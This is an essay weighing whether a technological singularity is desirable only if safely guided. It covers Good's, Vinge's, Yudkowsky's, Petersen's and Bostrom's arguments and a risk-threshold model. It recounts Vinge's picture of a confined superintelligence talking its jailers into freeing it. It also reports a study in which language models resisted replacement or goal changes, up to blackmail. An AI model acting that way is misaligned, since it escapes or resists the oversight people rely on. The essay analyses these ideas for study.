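# Is the singularity desirable only if it is guided safely?

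## What the claim says and the ways it could be false

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which superintelligence arrives and change outpaces people's ability to predict and control it. Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. This definition closely follows the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group. Many people who hope for the singularity think the arrival of superintelligence would be very good, but only if people guide it safely. The exact claim is that the singularity is desirable if, and only if, it is guided safely.

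The condition comes from a worry about power. Human intelligence let people develop tools and strategies to control their surroundings, and a superintelligent system would probably develop its own. Whether that went well for people would depend on what the system pursued. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Alignment researchers most want to avoid an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Safe guidance is broader than alignment and includes every technical or political measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe before and during the transition.

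### Where the condition came from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the essentials of the claim in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture at IBM. He imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine, which would lead to an "explosion". People would hand every problem of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He also thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore valued research on ordinary general-purpose computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to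 adapt.

Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is odd because it leaves people relying on the machine's cooperation when they are least able to check its advice. Good also opens the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. If waiting would be fatal, it is hard to see why anyone should delay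 building one until it can be made docile.

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. If this was unavoidable, he asked, "can events be guided so that we may survive?"

Most of Vinge's answer was discouraging. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that confining the machine would fail, and asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of thought for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.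 Building rules into the machine's mind would not work either, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than its unrestrained rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

The remaining option is to influence how the singularity starts. Vinge observed that small things trigger even the largest avalanche and that people are still free to set the initial conditions, though the right nudge may be far from clear. He suggested more work on intelligence amplification, which raises human abilities through networks and interfaces instead of building a separate artificial mind. Vinge also described the singularity as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and nobody can guide what is beyond control. The conditional claim still makes sense if most of the guiding happens beforehand.

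Supporters later became known as singularitarians, and their stock formula was that the singularity is possible, and desirable if guided prudently. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Mark Plus coined the name, Eliezer Yudkowsky narrowed it to activists who work for a singularity that benefits humanity as a whole, and others have applied it to anyone who predicts a singularity. The formula has varied less than the name's meaning. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a futurist's statement of the position, similarly treats machines with general human abilities as possible within a few decades, very hard to control, and capable of either deeply harmful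 or profoundly positive results.

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did most to popularise the idea, promised that the singularity would end disease, ageing and scarcity, and dated it to about 2045. Minds faster and better than ours are expected to discover, through research, how to repair bodies and how to make goods at almost no cost. Transpolitica lists cancer, dementia, heart disease and ageing itself among the conditions that might be cured. These are extrapolations from what human research has achieved, and no one can test in advance what a superhuman mind would discover. Supporters nonetheless count delay as a loss because, if ageing is curable, people die each year whom the cure would have saved.

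### What "if", "guided" and "desirable" leave open

The conditional claim combines two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The "if" half is that building superintelligence is better than not building it, provided it is guided safely. Someone who thinks that even an obedient superintelligence would leave human life empty rejects this half. The "only if" half is that not building superintelligence is better without safe guidance. Someone who thinks that the prospect of death from old age justifies almost any gamble rejects that half. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that control *would* bring benefits but that lack of control *could* bring ruin. The "only if" half is therefore a claim about risk, and judging it requires deciding how large a risk is too large.

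"Guided" is even less precise. It may refer to technical alignment, since Good wanted machines that aimed to serve human beings, or to pace, since he also wanted a longer transition. It may refer to government, through laws, inspections and treaties that determine who may build the machine and what they may do with it. Government would still be needed if the machine were aligned. Transpolitica warns that the first company or army to own such a machine might dominate all others, and a machine that obeyed its owner perfectly would make that easier. Finally, "guided" may imply the consent of the people who bear the risk. A laboratory could solve alignment, move slowly and obey every law while most of the world's population wanted it to stop.

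Whether the singularity is desirable depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by their effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On an impersonal view, we also count beings who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Suppose a catastrophe kills everyone now alive and prevents trillions of later births. The person-affecting view counts only the years that living people lose, and most of them would have died within the century anyway. On the impersonal view, the loss of trillions of future lives matters far more. A fifty-year delay, by contrast, matters more on the person-affecting view, because many people now alive would miss their chance of a cure for ageing. On the impersonal view, fifty years matters little in a future that may last millions of years, as long as humanity survives the wait.

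Few writers hold either view in a pure form. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out the person-affecting case in detail and compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He explained in a note to the online version that he had also planned an impersonal analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but had set it aside because of length. He evidently also wrote a reply in the paper's discussion, saying that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered but regards it as a possible component of a more complex view.

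A wider reading of "desirable" considers what is good for any mind, including machine minds. On this reading, success can look worse as well as better. Vinge imagined a posthuman world in which minds of roughly human ability serve as components of larger ones, some of them so single-minded that a person like that in his day would have been put in a mental hospital. Catastrophe can also look better, because on the successor view a future run by machines could be good even if humans lost control or died out.

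### How much risk is acceptable

A short calculation brings these disagreements onto one scale. Let G be the value of success, L the value of what follows a catastrophe, and B the value of not building. Let p be the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe. Whoever builds gets G with probability 1 − p and L with probability p, so building is better on average when

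(1 − p)G + pL > B.

As long as success is better than catastrophe, this rearranges to

p < (G − B)/(G − L).

The fraction on the right is the acceptable risk, the probability of catastrophe above which building superintelligence is worse than not building it. The numerator is how much better success would be than a future without superintelligence, and the denominator is how much better success would be than catastrophe. If a future without superintelligence has a value of B = 1, extinction has a value of L = 0, and success is twice as good as the future without superintelligence (G = 2), the acceptable risk is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or 50%. The other rows below change one value at a time. All the numbers are invented.

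| Assumption | G | B | L | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success doubles the value of the future | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Success is worth ten times as much as not building | 10 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Not building is nearly as good as success | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 5% |
| Catastrophe is far worse than extinction | 2 | 1 | −8 | 10% |
| Not building is as bad as extinction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The person-affecting view pushes the figure towards 90%, since living people have only a few decades left without a cure for ageing and might gain centuries with one. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom's simplest model gives a figure as high as 97%. The impersonal view pushes it towards 5%, at least if "not building" means "not building yet", because a civilisation that waits keeps nearly all of its long future and can still build later, when the risk may be lower. How much of that future it keeps depends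 on the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or disaster from causes other than superintelligence. Vinge's suggestion that physical extinction may not be the scariest outcome belongs in the row with a negative L. Good's opening sentence, read literally, belongs in the last row, because if humanity cannot survive without the machine, any risk short of certainty is worth taking, whether or not the machine is docile.

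The answer also depends on who is weighing the risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of this kind, risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a company that would launch at any risk below 20% will wait if the risk is 30%. If a safety technique halves the risk to 15%, the company will launch, and the world will bear a 15% risk where it had borne none from that company.

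The conditional claim is true if the probability of catastrophe is below the acceptable risk with guidance and above it without guidance. For example, if the acceptable risk is 50%, the claim is true when the probability is 10% with guidance and 70% without.

The formula includes only two outcomes, though there could be many, and it leaves out consent. It also values a gamble at its average outcome, which a cautious person may refuse to do when everyone's life is at stake. Finally, it assumes that someone can choose B. If Vinge was right that the singularity will come if it can, even with every government afraid of it, then not building it is impossible, and the only remaining question is how far guidance can lower p.

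### Five ways to reject the claim

One way to reject the "only if" half of the claim is to argue that the acceptable risk is so high that even the unguided risk falls below it. If success is worth ten times as much as not building, and catastrophe is worth nothing, the limit is 90%, so an unguided launch with a 70% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Safety would still be worth a great deal, since cutting the risk from 70% to 10% would raise the average value of building from 3 to 9 times the value of not building. But people would not have to refuse to build without it.

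The successor view drops the "only if" for a different reason, that L is not so bad. Raising L from 0 to 0.5 in the first row, on the assumption that machine successors would live lives of some worth, raises the acceptable risk from 50% to 67%. Once L is as high as B, no probability of catastrophe is too high. The argument then depends on whether the machines that outlive us would have anything of value in their lives, which cannot be settled by measuring their intelligence.

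Other critics attack G. If a world with a perfectly controlled superintelligence would be no better than a world without one, the numerator is zero or negative and no risk is acceptable. The "if" half of the claim then fails, and better engineering cannot repair it, because the objection applies even when control is perfect.

Someone can also agree about all three values and still oppose building because they think nobody can bring the guided risk low enough. Vinge's objections to laws, confinement and built-in rules are early arguments of this type. People who hold this view may grant that a safely guided singularity would be wonderful, but they dispute that safe guidance is available. They conclude that nobody should build, either ever or until the guidance exists.

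Finally, the claim could be false because G, L and p don't describe anything real. There may be no runaway coming, or the forecasts may rest on so little that any probability of catastrophe is a guess. Vinge took the first possibility seriously and described what it would look like. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the hardware of the early 1990s fell short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up".

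## Yudkowsky's early case that superintelligence would be good by default, and why he dropped it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, and he and Nate Soares called for a halt in a 2025 book. But as a teenager in the late 1990s, he thought people should build it as fast as they could and did not need to guide it, because a mind that intelligent would work out what was right and do it. If that is correct, the singularity would be desirable even without safe guidance.

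### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of essays reconstructing his old reasoning, that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would understand it better than people could. He admitted that he did not know what morality ultimately was, but he found an argument that seemed to make his ignorance harmless.

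Yudkowsky's early argument began with the premise that life either has meaning or does not. "Meaning" here is objective, so if it exists, some outcomes are better than others whatever anyone wants. If life has no meaning, a world of happy people is worth no more than a dead one. Nobody then has a reason to prefer one action to another, so this possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life does have meaning, a superintelligence will be better than people at discovering what is valuable, and it will act on what it discovers. Building one is therefore right if anything is right, and the sooner the better. Yudkowsky also concluded that no two people on Earth could have a justified conflict of interest over the singularity.

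The arithmetic is simple. Let m be the probability that life has meaning, and V(a) the value of action a if it does. The average value of a is then

m × V(a) + (1 − m) × 0,

and a beats another action b by m × (V(a) − V(b)). The size of m affects how much is at stake but never which action comes out ahead. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that life has meaning should act exactly like someone who is certain of it.

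Yudkowsky (1999) built this reasoning into a design for an AI in *Re: FAQ Additions*, a mailing list post. The machine starts with no goals. It considers both possibilities, finds that the meaningless one cancels out, and acts as if some unknown goal G has value. Thinking about G helps to achieve it, whatever it turns out to be, so the machine already has something to do. Yudkowsky claimed that a goal from the programmers would not change much. A machine told to make humans happy would treat the instruction as one more fact about the world and form its own estimate of what human happiness was worth. He thought the estimate would probably be positive but did not promise that.

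Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the construction of devices atom by atom, to lead to a short and devastating war. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, written in December 1999, he described the purpose of AI as ending human history before it turned ugly in that way. He also did not think that human history had to continue. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is to "become or create our successors".

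Yudkowsky had already accepted that people might not survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He recommended the singularity anyway, arguing that all earlier generations had died, that humanity would certainly die within a billion years, and that it did not seem so horrible to him if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He said his dedication would hardly change whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%, which implies that he would accept a risk of at least 90%.

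### Where the argument fails

The argument sets aside the case in which nothing has meaning by treating value as something the universe either contains or lacks. If the universe lacks it, every outcome has zero value and nobody has grounds for complaint. But people have preferences whether or not objective value exists. Someone convinced that nothing had objective value would still pull their hand out of a fire and object to a machine that planned to kill them.

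Once those preferences count, the second term of the sum is no longer zero. Suppose m is 50%, building the machine is worth 10 if life has meaning, and if life has no meaning, the machine kills everyone, which people rate at −100. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100), or −45. Yudkowsky's version gives +5 because it counts the deaths as zero.

Dan Fabulich, another member of the mailing list, pointed out in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) that "some goals have value" and "no goals have value" omit a third possibility, that a goal has value to one agent and not to others. A machine might rate breaking him down for spare parts as good, he might rate it as bad, and both could be correct. In that case he should not support building the machine. Yudkowsky replied in March 1999 that he had since separated his design from objective morality. The machine only had to assume that one of its options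 was the most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This reply preserves the machine's reasoning but removes the reason for building it, because if an option is correct only to the AI, people have no grounds for expecting it to suit them.

The second fault is in the step from discovering what is right to doing it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had equated "right" with an argument that would compel any mind, without ever justifying this. People think it is right to rescue a drowning child because of what would otherwise happen to the child, and they would still think so if they learned that some possible mind was unmoved by that reason. If some argument drove every possible mind to fill the universe with identical crystals, that would be a strange fact about minds, and it would give people no reason to call the crystals good. A superintelligence could also understand human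 morality perfectly without being motivated to follow it, as a historian can understand a dead religion without practicing it.

In the February 1999 exchange, preserved in Yudkowsky's post, Nick Bostrom suggested requiring the machines to respect human rights from the start. He argued that if an objective morality exists, the machines should discover it and change their values despite this requirement, and if none exists, people would have at least some protection. Yudkowsky replied that he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, although he preferred to give the machine reasons instead of fixed goals. He worried that a conflict between an imposed goal and the machine's own version of it could drive the machine insane. Bostrom's proposal is hard for an optimist to refuse, because the precaution does little harm if the optimist is right and could save everyone if he is wrong.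 But it depends on machines being able to revise their starting values, and it becomes less attractive if the safety work causes a long delay.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised April 2001) defines a singularitarian as someone who considers it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to do so. The definition contains no safety condition. A singularitarian may believe that the singularity will exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die too. Someone who hopes to be the first mind copied into a computer and leave everyone else behind does not qualify.

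In the same document, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that super-ethical meant kind and loving. He still thought the first was probably true, but he marked the second as unknown. He wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for atoms. He added that the machines might be right to do so, and that people might agree if they were intelligent enough to understand the issues.

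By this point Yudkowsky could no longer argue for speed by claiming that superintelligence would be good for people, so he gave other reasons. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also pointed out that about 150,000 people died every day, and argued that delay would require coercion, which would push the research into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists. He thought that even a singularity certain to kill everyone, which he named a "Shiva-Singularity", might be a goal all of humanity could share, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He did not propose asking people whether they accepted this goal, and few of those who would die would consider it a good outcome.

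A small doubt in 2000 eventually led Yudkowsky to abandon his case. He remembers wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be especially right to respect their wishes. But people with such wishes had a motive to oppose his project now and to support one that respected them, so there was a conflict of interest after all. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky felt he could not honestly take Atkins's money while planning to build something Atkins would regret. He therefore began to work out how to program a fallback morality into a machine, which forced him to think about morality in terms a programmer could use.

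Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the features an AI would need to be benevolent, or "Friendly". It proposes making Friendliness the AI's only ultimate goal. Everything else, including improving its own abilities, would be worth doing only as a means to that goal.

Yudkowsky did not yet admit that he had been wrong. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. This fallback made doubt easier, because he could concede a 10% chance of error, and then 20%, without concluding that the world was lost. It also let him keep his plan to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, even though he had given up the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

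In 2002 Yudkowsky was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome. The effect steers events even though it has no mind and did not evolve. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection steer events, and this third example led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, which *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines as one that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An artificial optimisation process needs incoming information, a way to act, a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, whether or not that future was good.

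He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. Insofar as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned every region of space it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is presumably because the machine did not know its goal, G. Such a machine should collect whatever would help with almost any goal, and it would never stop if there were no objective goal to find.

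In the discussion under the essay, a commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimisation process of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not tidy maximisers but thought the insight still held. The objection does limit what Yudkowsky had shown, because he had worked out what only one design would do, and others could behave differently. But that design had been his best case for safety by default, and he took six years to notice that it was lethal.

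Yudkowsky abandoned this position in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that his arguments for tolerating risk had depended on his knowing too little to see how large it was. He argued that being more careful than one's rivals did not help, because even the best project in the world could kill everyone. The only policy that would have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Over four years, the risk he would accept had fallen from at least 90% to almost nothing.

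One commenter objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful machine, so anyone who followed this policy would lose the race to someone who did not. Another answered that there is no point in finishing first with a plan that does not lead to a good outcome. Both can be right, because a cautious builder may avoid causing a catastrophe and still fail to prevent one. A rule for one laboratory therefore cannot determine whether the singularity will be safe.

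### The orthogonality thesis

The principle behind the reversal was named the orthogonality thesis ten years later. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Bostrom allowed for some caveats, such as that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

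The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. It is enough to defeat Yudkowsky's early argument, which depended on every superintelligence finding and following the good, but it doesn't show that an unguided superintelligence would probably be harmful. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect kind machines, on the grounds that people will choose kind goals for them.

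The danger also depends on timing. Muehlhauser and Helm note in a paper on machine ethics that one proposed solution is to make a self-improving machine want what people want before they lose control of it. A machine that learned good values only after that point would have pursued other goals in the meantime.

### Whether reasoning could lead machines to ethics

The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself requires respect for other rational beings. David Chalmers applied this dispute to the singularity in a 2010 paper. According to a LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, he noted that most proposals for giving machines safe values assume that Hume was right. If Kant was right, people will be less able to constrain a superintelligent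 machine's values, but those values will be better the more rational the machine is.

So on the Kantian view, guidance is harder to provide and less necessary. Yet a Humean can accept Kant's account of reason and still fear superintelligence. Bostrom answers such arguments by saying that an agent could be faultless at choosing means, and therefore highly intelligent, while lacking whatever sensitivity to objective reasons full rationality requires. Since the danger comes from skill at choosing means, Kantians would have to show that no machine can acquire that skill without also acquiring the sensitivity.

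In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the American philosopher Steve Petersen tried to show something close to this. He played devil's advocate against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), using premises he thought Bostrom already accepted. He challenged Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into them.

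Petersen points out that "maximise paperclips" is not yet a definite goal, because it leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips that nobody is left to use, or paperclips too small to hold any paper, say 20 nanometres long. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He suggests that the standard could be coherence, which means fitting the machine's possible goals and its beliefs about the world together with as little conflict as possible. Coherence is definite enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal itself.

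Coherence must also hold over time. Petersen borrows a character called Hortense, who cares about pain unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knows that she will be horrified when the day comes, and so has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent, unlike Hortense, cooperates with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. A shared goal, passed from each to the next, unites them.

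Petersen adds that the chain also extends backwards. The machine's designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so to learn its goal it should consider why they wanted paperclips. They wanted useful ones, and paperclips are useful only if there are living people with paper to clip. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge through paperclips, the machine would see that other people had shaped her goals too. It would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

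The backward step is the weakest. An agent tries to keep its future selves committed to its present goal because it wants that goal achieved, and it has no similar reason to serve whoever made it. Evolution gave people desires for food and sex because these led their ancestors to reproduce, but people who learn this do not usually decide to have as many children as possible. A machine could likewise know exactly what its designers wanted and treat this as only a fact about its past. Making its goals coherent would not make them kind unless kindness had enough weight among them to begin with. Petersen himself mentions a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering, an example that the philosopher Allan Gibbard used against Kantians.

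Petersen also admits an exception. Programmers might be able to specify one exact type of paperclip, down to the alloy and the tolerances, and a machine with that simple goal would have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at about 30%, and he agrees that people should tread very carefully. If every other case ended in catastrophe, which he does not claim, an unguided launch would carry about a 70% risk of catastrophe. The best defence of good-by-default therefore gives people who are not already willing to take a large risk no reason to reject the claim that the singularity is desirable only if it is guided safely.

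### A moral machine may not be an obedient one

Petersen's 30% might still seem too low for machines whose makers deliberately teach them ethics, but succeeding at this could create another problem, because an ethical agent sometimes refuses orders. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested this on language models. They used Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers to fit a written list of principles, the constitution. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. If someone asks how to steal a grandfather's wallet, for instance, the rewritten answer is a refusal that explains why the theft would be wrong.

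The researchers wrote three constitutions. The Virtuous constitution follows Aristotle's account of how rational agents flourish and prescribes honesty, justice and temperance, along with autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence. The Subordinate constitution adapts Aristotle's notorious description of the "natural slave", whose purposes come from someone else. The Generic constitution lists ordinary principles for a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers ran the main experiments on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and repeated the central comparisons with two larger ones.

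To measure what they called existential risk, they asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements across 13 categories, such as a wish for power or for freedom from human monitoring. They also tested behaviour in larger models. In 50 scenarios a person with plausible authority pressed the model over several turns to give up control of a process, access to computing power or the ability to act without approval. In another 240 the model read office emails and learned that its organisation planned to replace it, restrict its tools or change its goals. Separate tests measured how readily the models helped with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and other harmful requests. The small model showed this pattern:

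| Constitution | Endorsement of power and independence | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Highest | Low |
| Generic | Between the other two | Low |
| Subordinate | Lowest by far | Highest of the three |

In the behavioural tests, the Virtuous models also resisted human intervention more than the Subordinate ones, but they were safer when the task was harmful. Del Pinal and colleagues then further trained a model that already had Generic training. More Virtuous training made it endorse more of the risky statements, more Subordinate training made it endorse fewer, and more Generic training had no significant effect. Even the Subordinate models improved on the original small model, which gave unsafe answers to 96% of harmful requests before any safety training.

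The study's title is stronger than its evidence. The tests measured a preference for independence and power, and the researchers say this does not reveal what a superintelligence would ultimately want or how it would treat people. A superintelligence might let people flourish, but whether they did would no longer be entirely up to them. The email scenarios counted both blackmail and asking for reconsideration as acting against the decision, although most people would want a conscientious employee to ask for reconsideration. A constitution that praises autonomy will naturally produce a model that values it. The difference also appeared in models trained only on ordinary safety requests, with no examples about power or oversight, which is more surprising. An ideal of virtue with more room for humility might have produced a more deferential model.

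The experiment also bears on the orthogonality thesis, because the same starting model acquired opposite attitudes to human control when the researchers changed the text that guided its training. The values of these models depended on their training, but the models are far from superintelligent, so the result cannot rule out Petersen's idea that much better reasoners would converge in their values.

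If moral machines are not controllable, "guided safely" can mean either giving machines good character or making them obedient. Makers who rely on good character have to get it right beforehand, because a machine with subtly wrong values and a strong sense of its own dignity will resist correction. Obedience lets people repair such mistakes, but it makes the machine as dangerous as whoever gives the orders. The American AI company Anthropic asks its Claude models, in their 2026 constitution, to be good, wise and virtuous agents, and Del Pinal and colleagues name this as a case to which their findings apply.

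In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom had already suggested that machines defer to people first and gain their freedom later. He would let them change their own goals only once they knew precisely what they were doing, much as nobody lets a small child experiment with dangerous drugs. Deference would protect people while the machines' values were in doubt. Somebody would still have to decide when a machine was ready, and they would understand it less with each improvement.

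## Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters more than speed

Waiting until a machine is safe to launch has a downside, which is enormous by some measures. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling space. He concluded that this figure supports caution, even though it seems to favor haste. His paper is about advanced technology in general, but it applies to superintelligence because a superintelligence could probably develop the technology for settling space much sooner than people could.

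### What a second of delay costs

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and Bostrom estimated how many people that energy could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might build planet-sized computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations a second, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means that 10^38 potential lives are never lived, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29 lives a second.

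Some readers will doubt that simulated people are possible, so Bostrom repeated the estimate for biological humans. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10^13) lives. He declined to use a published estimate of at least 10^46 lives a century because it assumed that a civilisation could put all the wasted energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

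Whether these unlived lives are a loss is an ethical question. Bostrom assumed that the lives would be worth living, that a happy life is worth just as much however many others exist, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He thought the last two assumptions could be relaxed somewhat. On these assumptions, bringing settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would then seem obliged to develop technology as fast as possible.

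### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom rejected that conclusion because delay would lose a far smaller share of the future than catastrophe would. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years. A thirty-year delay would lose thirty of those years, but an existential catastrophe would lose all of them, so each percentage point of risk means an average loss of ten million years. By Bostrom's own estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He therefore thought utilitarians could simplify their theory to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

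The number of lives per second does not affect this comparison. Whether the supercluster would hold 10^38 people or 10^23, the number multiplies the losses from both delay and catastrophe, so it cancels out. The comparison depends on how long the future would last relative to the delay.

The argument supports the "only if" half of the conditional claim, but not giving up superintelligence permanently. If people could never settle space without superintelligence, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would forfeit most of humanity's potential. Later writers have blurred the difference between delay and permanent loss. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom's paper used the phrase for the cost of expanding into space late, but people now usually use it for the cost of never expanding at all.

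Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. On this view, if nobody alive in 2003 would live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. He considered this a very large disaster, but one comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs within their lifetimes below 1%. People might then live for billions of subjective years, but only if the technology arrived before they died. This gives the person-affecting view a reason for speed, and in 2026 Bostrom found that the view often justifies accepting high risks.

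### How long to wait

Waiting is also dangerous, because a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity before it launches anything. An exchange rate of ten million years per percentage point therefore does not by itself justify waiting almost indefinitely. Binder (2021) built a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom summarised in his 2026 paper. The model compares "state" risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, with "transition" risk, which humanity takes once, at launch.

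Let h be the background hazard, counting only events that would end humanity's prospects, and let p(t) be the catastrophe probability if the launch happens after t years. Humanity survives the wait with probability exp(−ht), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). The chance of a good outcome is

W(t) = exp(−ht)(1 − p(t)).

To find the best date, take the logarithm of W, differentiate it, and set the result to zero. This gives

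−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = h,

where p′(t) is the rate at which the launch risk changes, a negative number while the risk is falling. The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the chance of disaster in the meantime. People should wait while the left side is larger and launch when the two are equal.

Suppose the launch risk p starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Then −p′ equals 0.1p, and the condition becomes 0.1p/(1 − p) = 0.001, so p is about 1%. The risk takes about 30 years to fall that far. The table compares other waits.

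| Wait | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 years | 99.0% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 30 years | 97.0% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 60 years | 94.2% | 0.05% | 94.1% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 0.001% | 90.5% |

Waiting too long does much less harm here than launching at once. The starting risk affects only how long to wait. The best launch risk depends on the background hazard and the speed of safety progress, and nobody knows either well. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that an estimate of 0.1% for annual extinction risk is at least ten times too high. It adds that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. With an annual hazard of 0.01%, the best launch risk falls to about 0.1% and the wait grows to 53 years.

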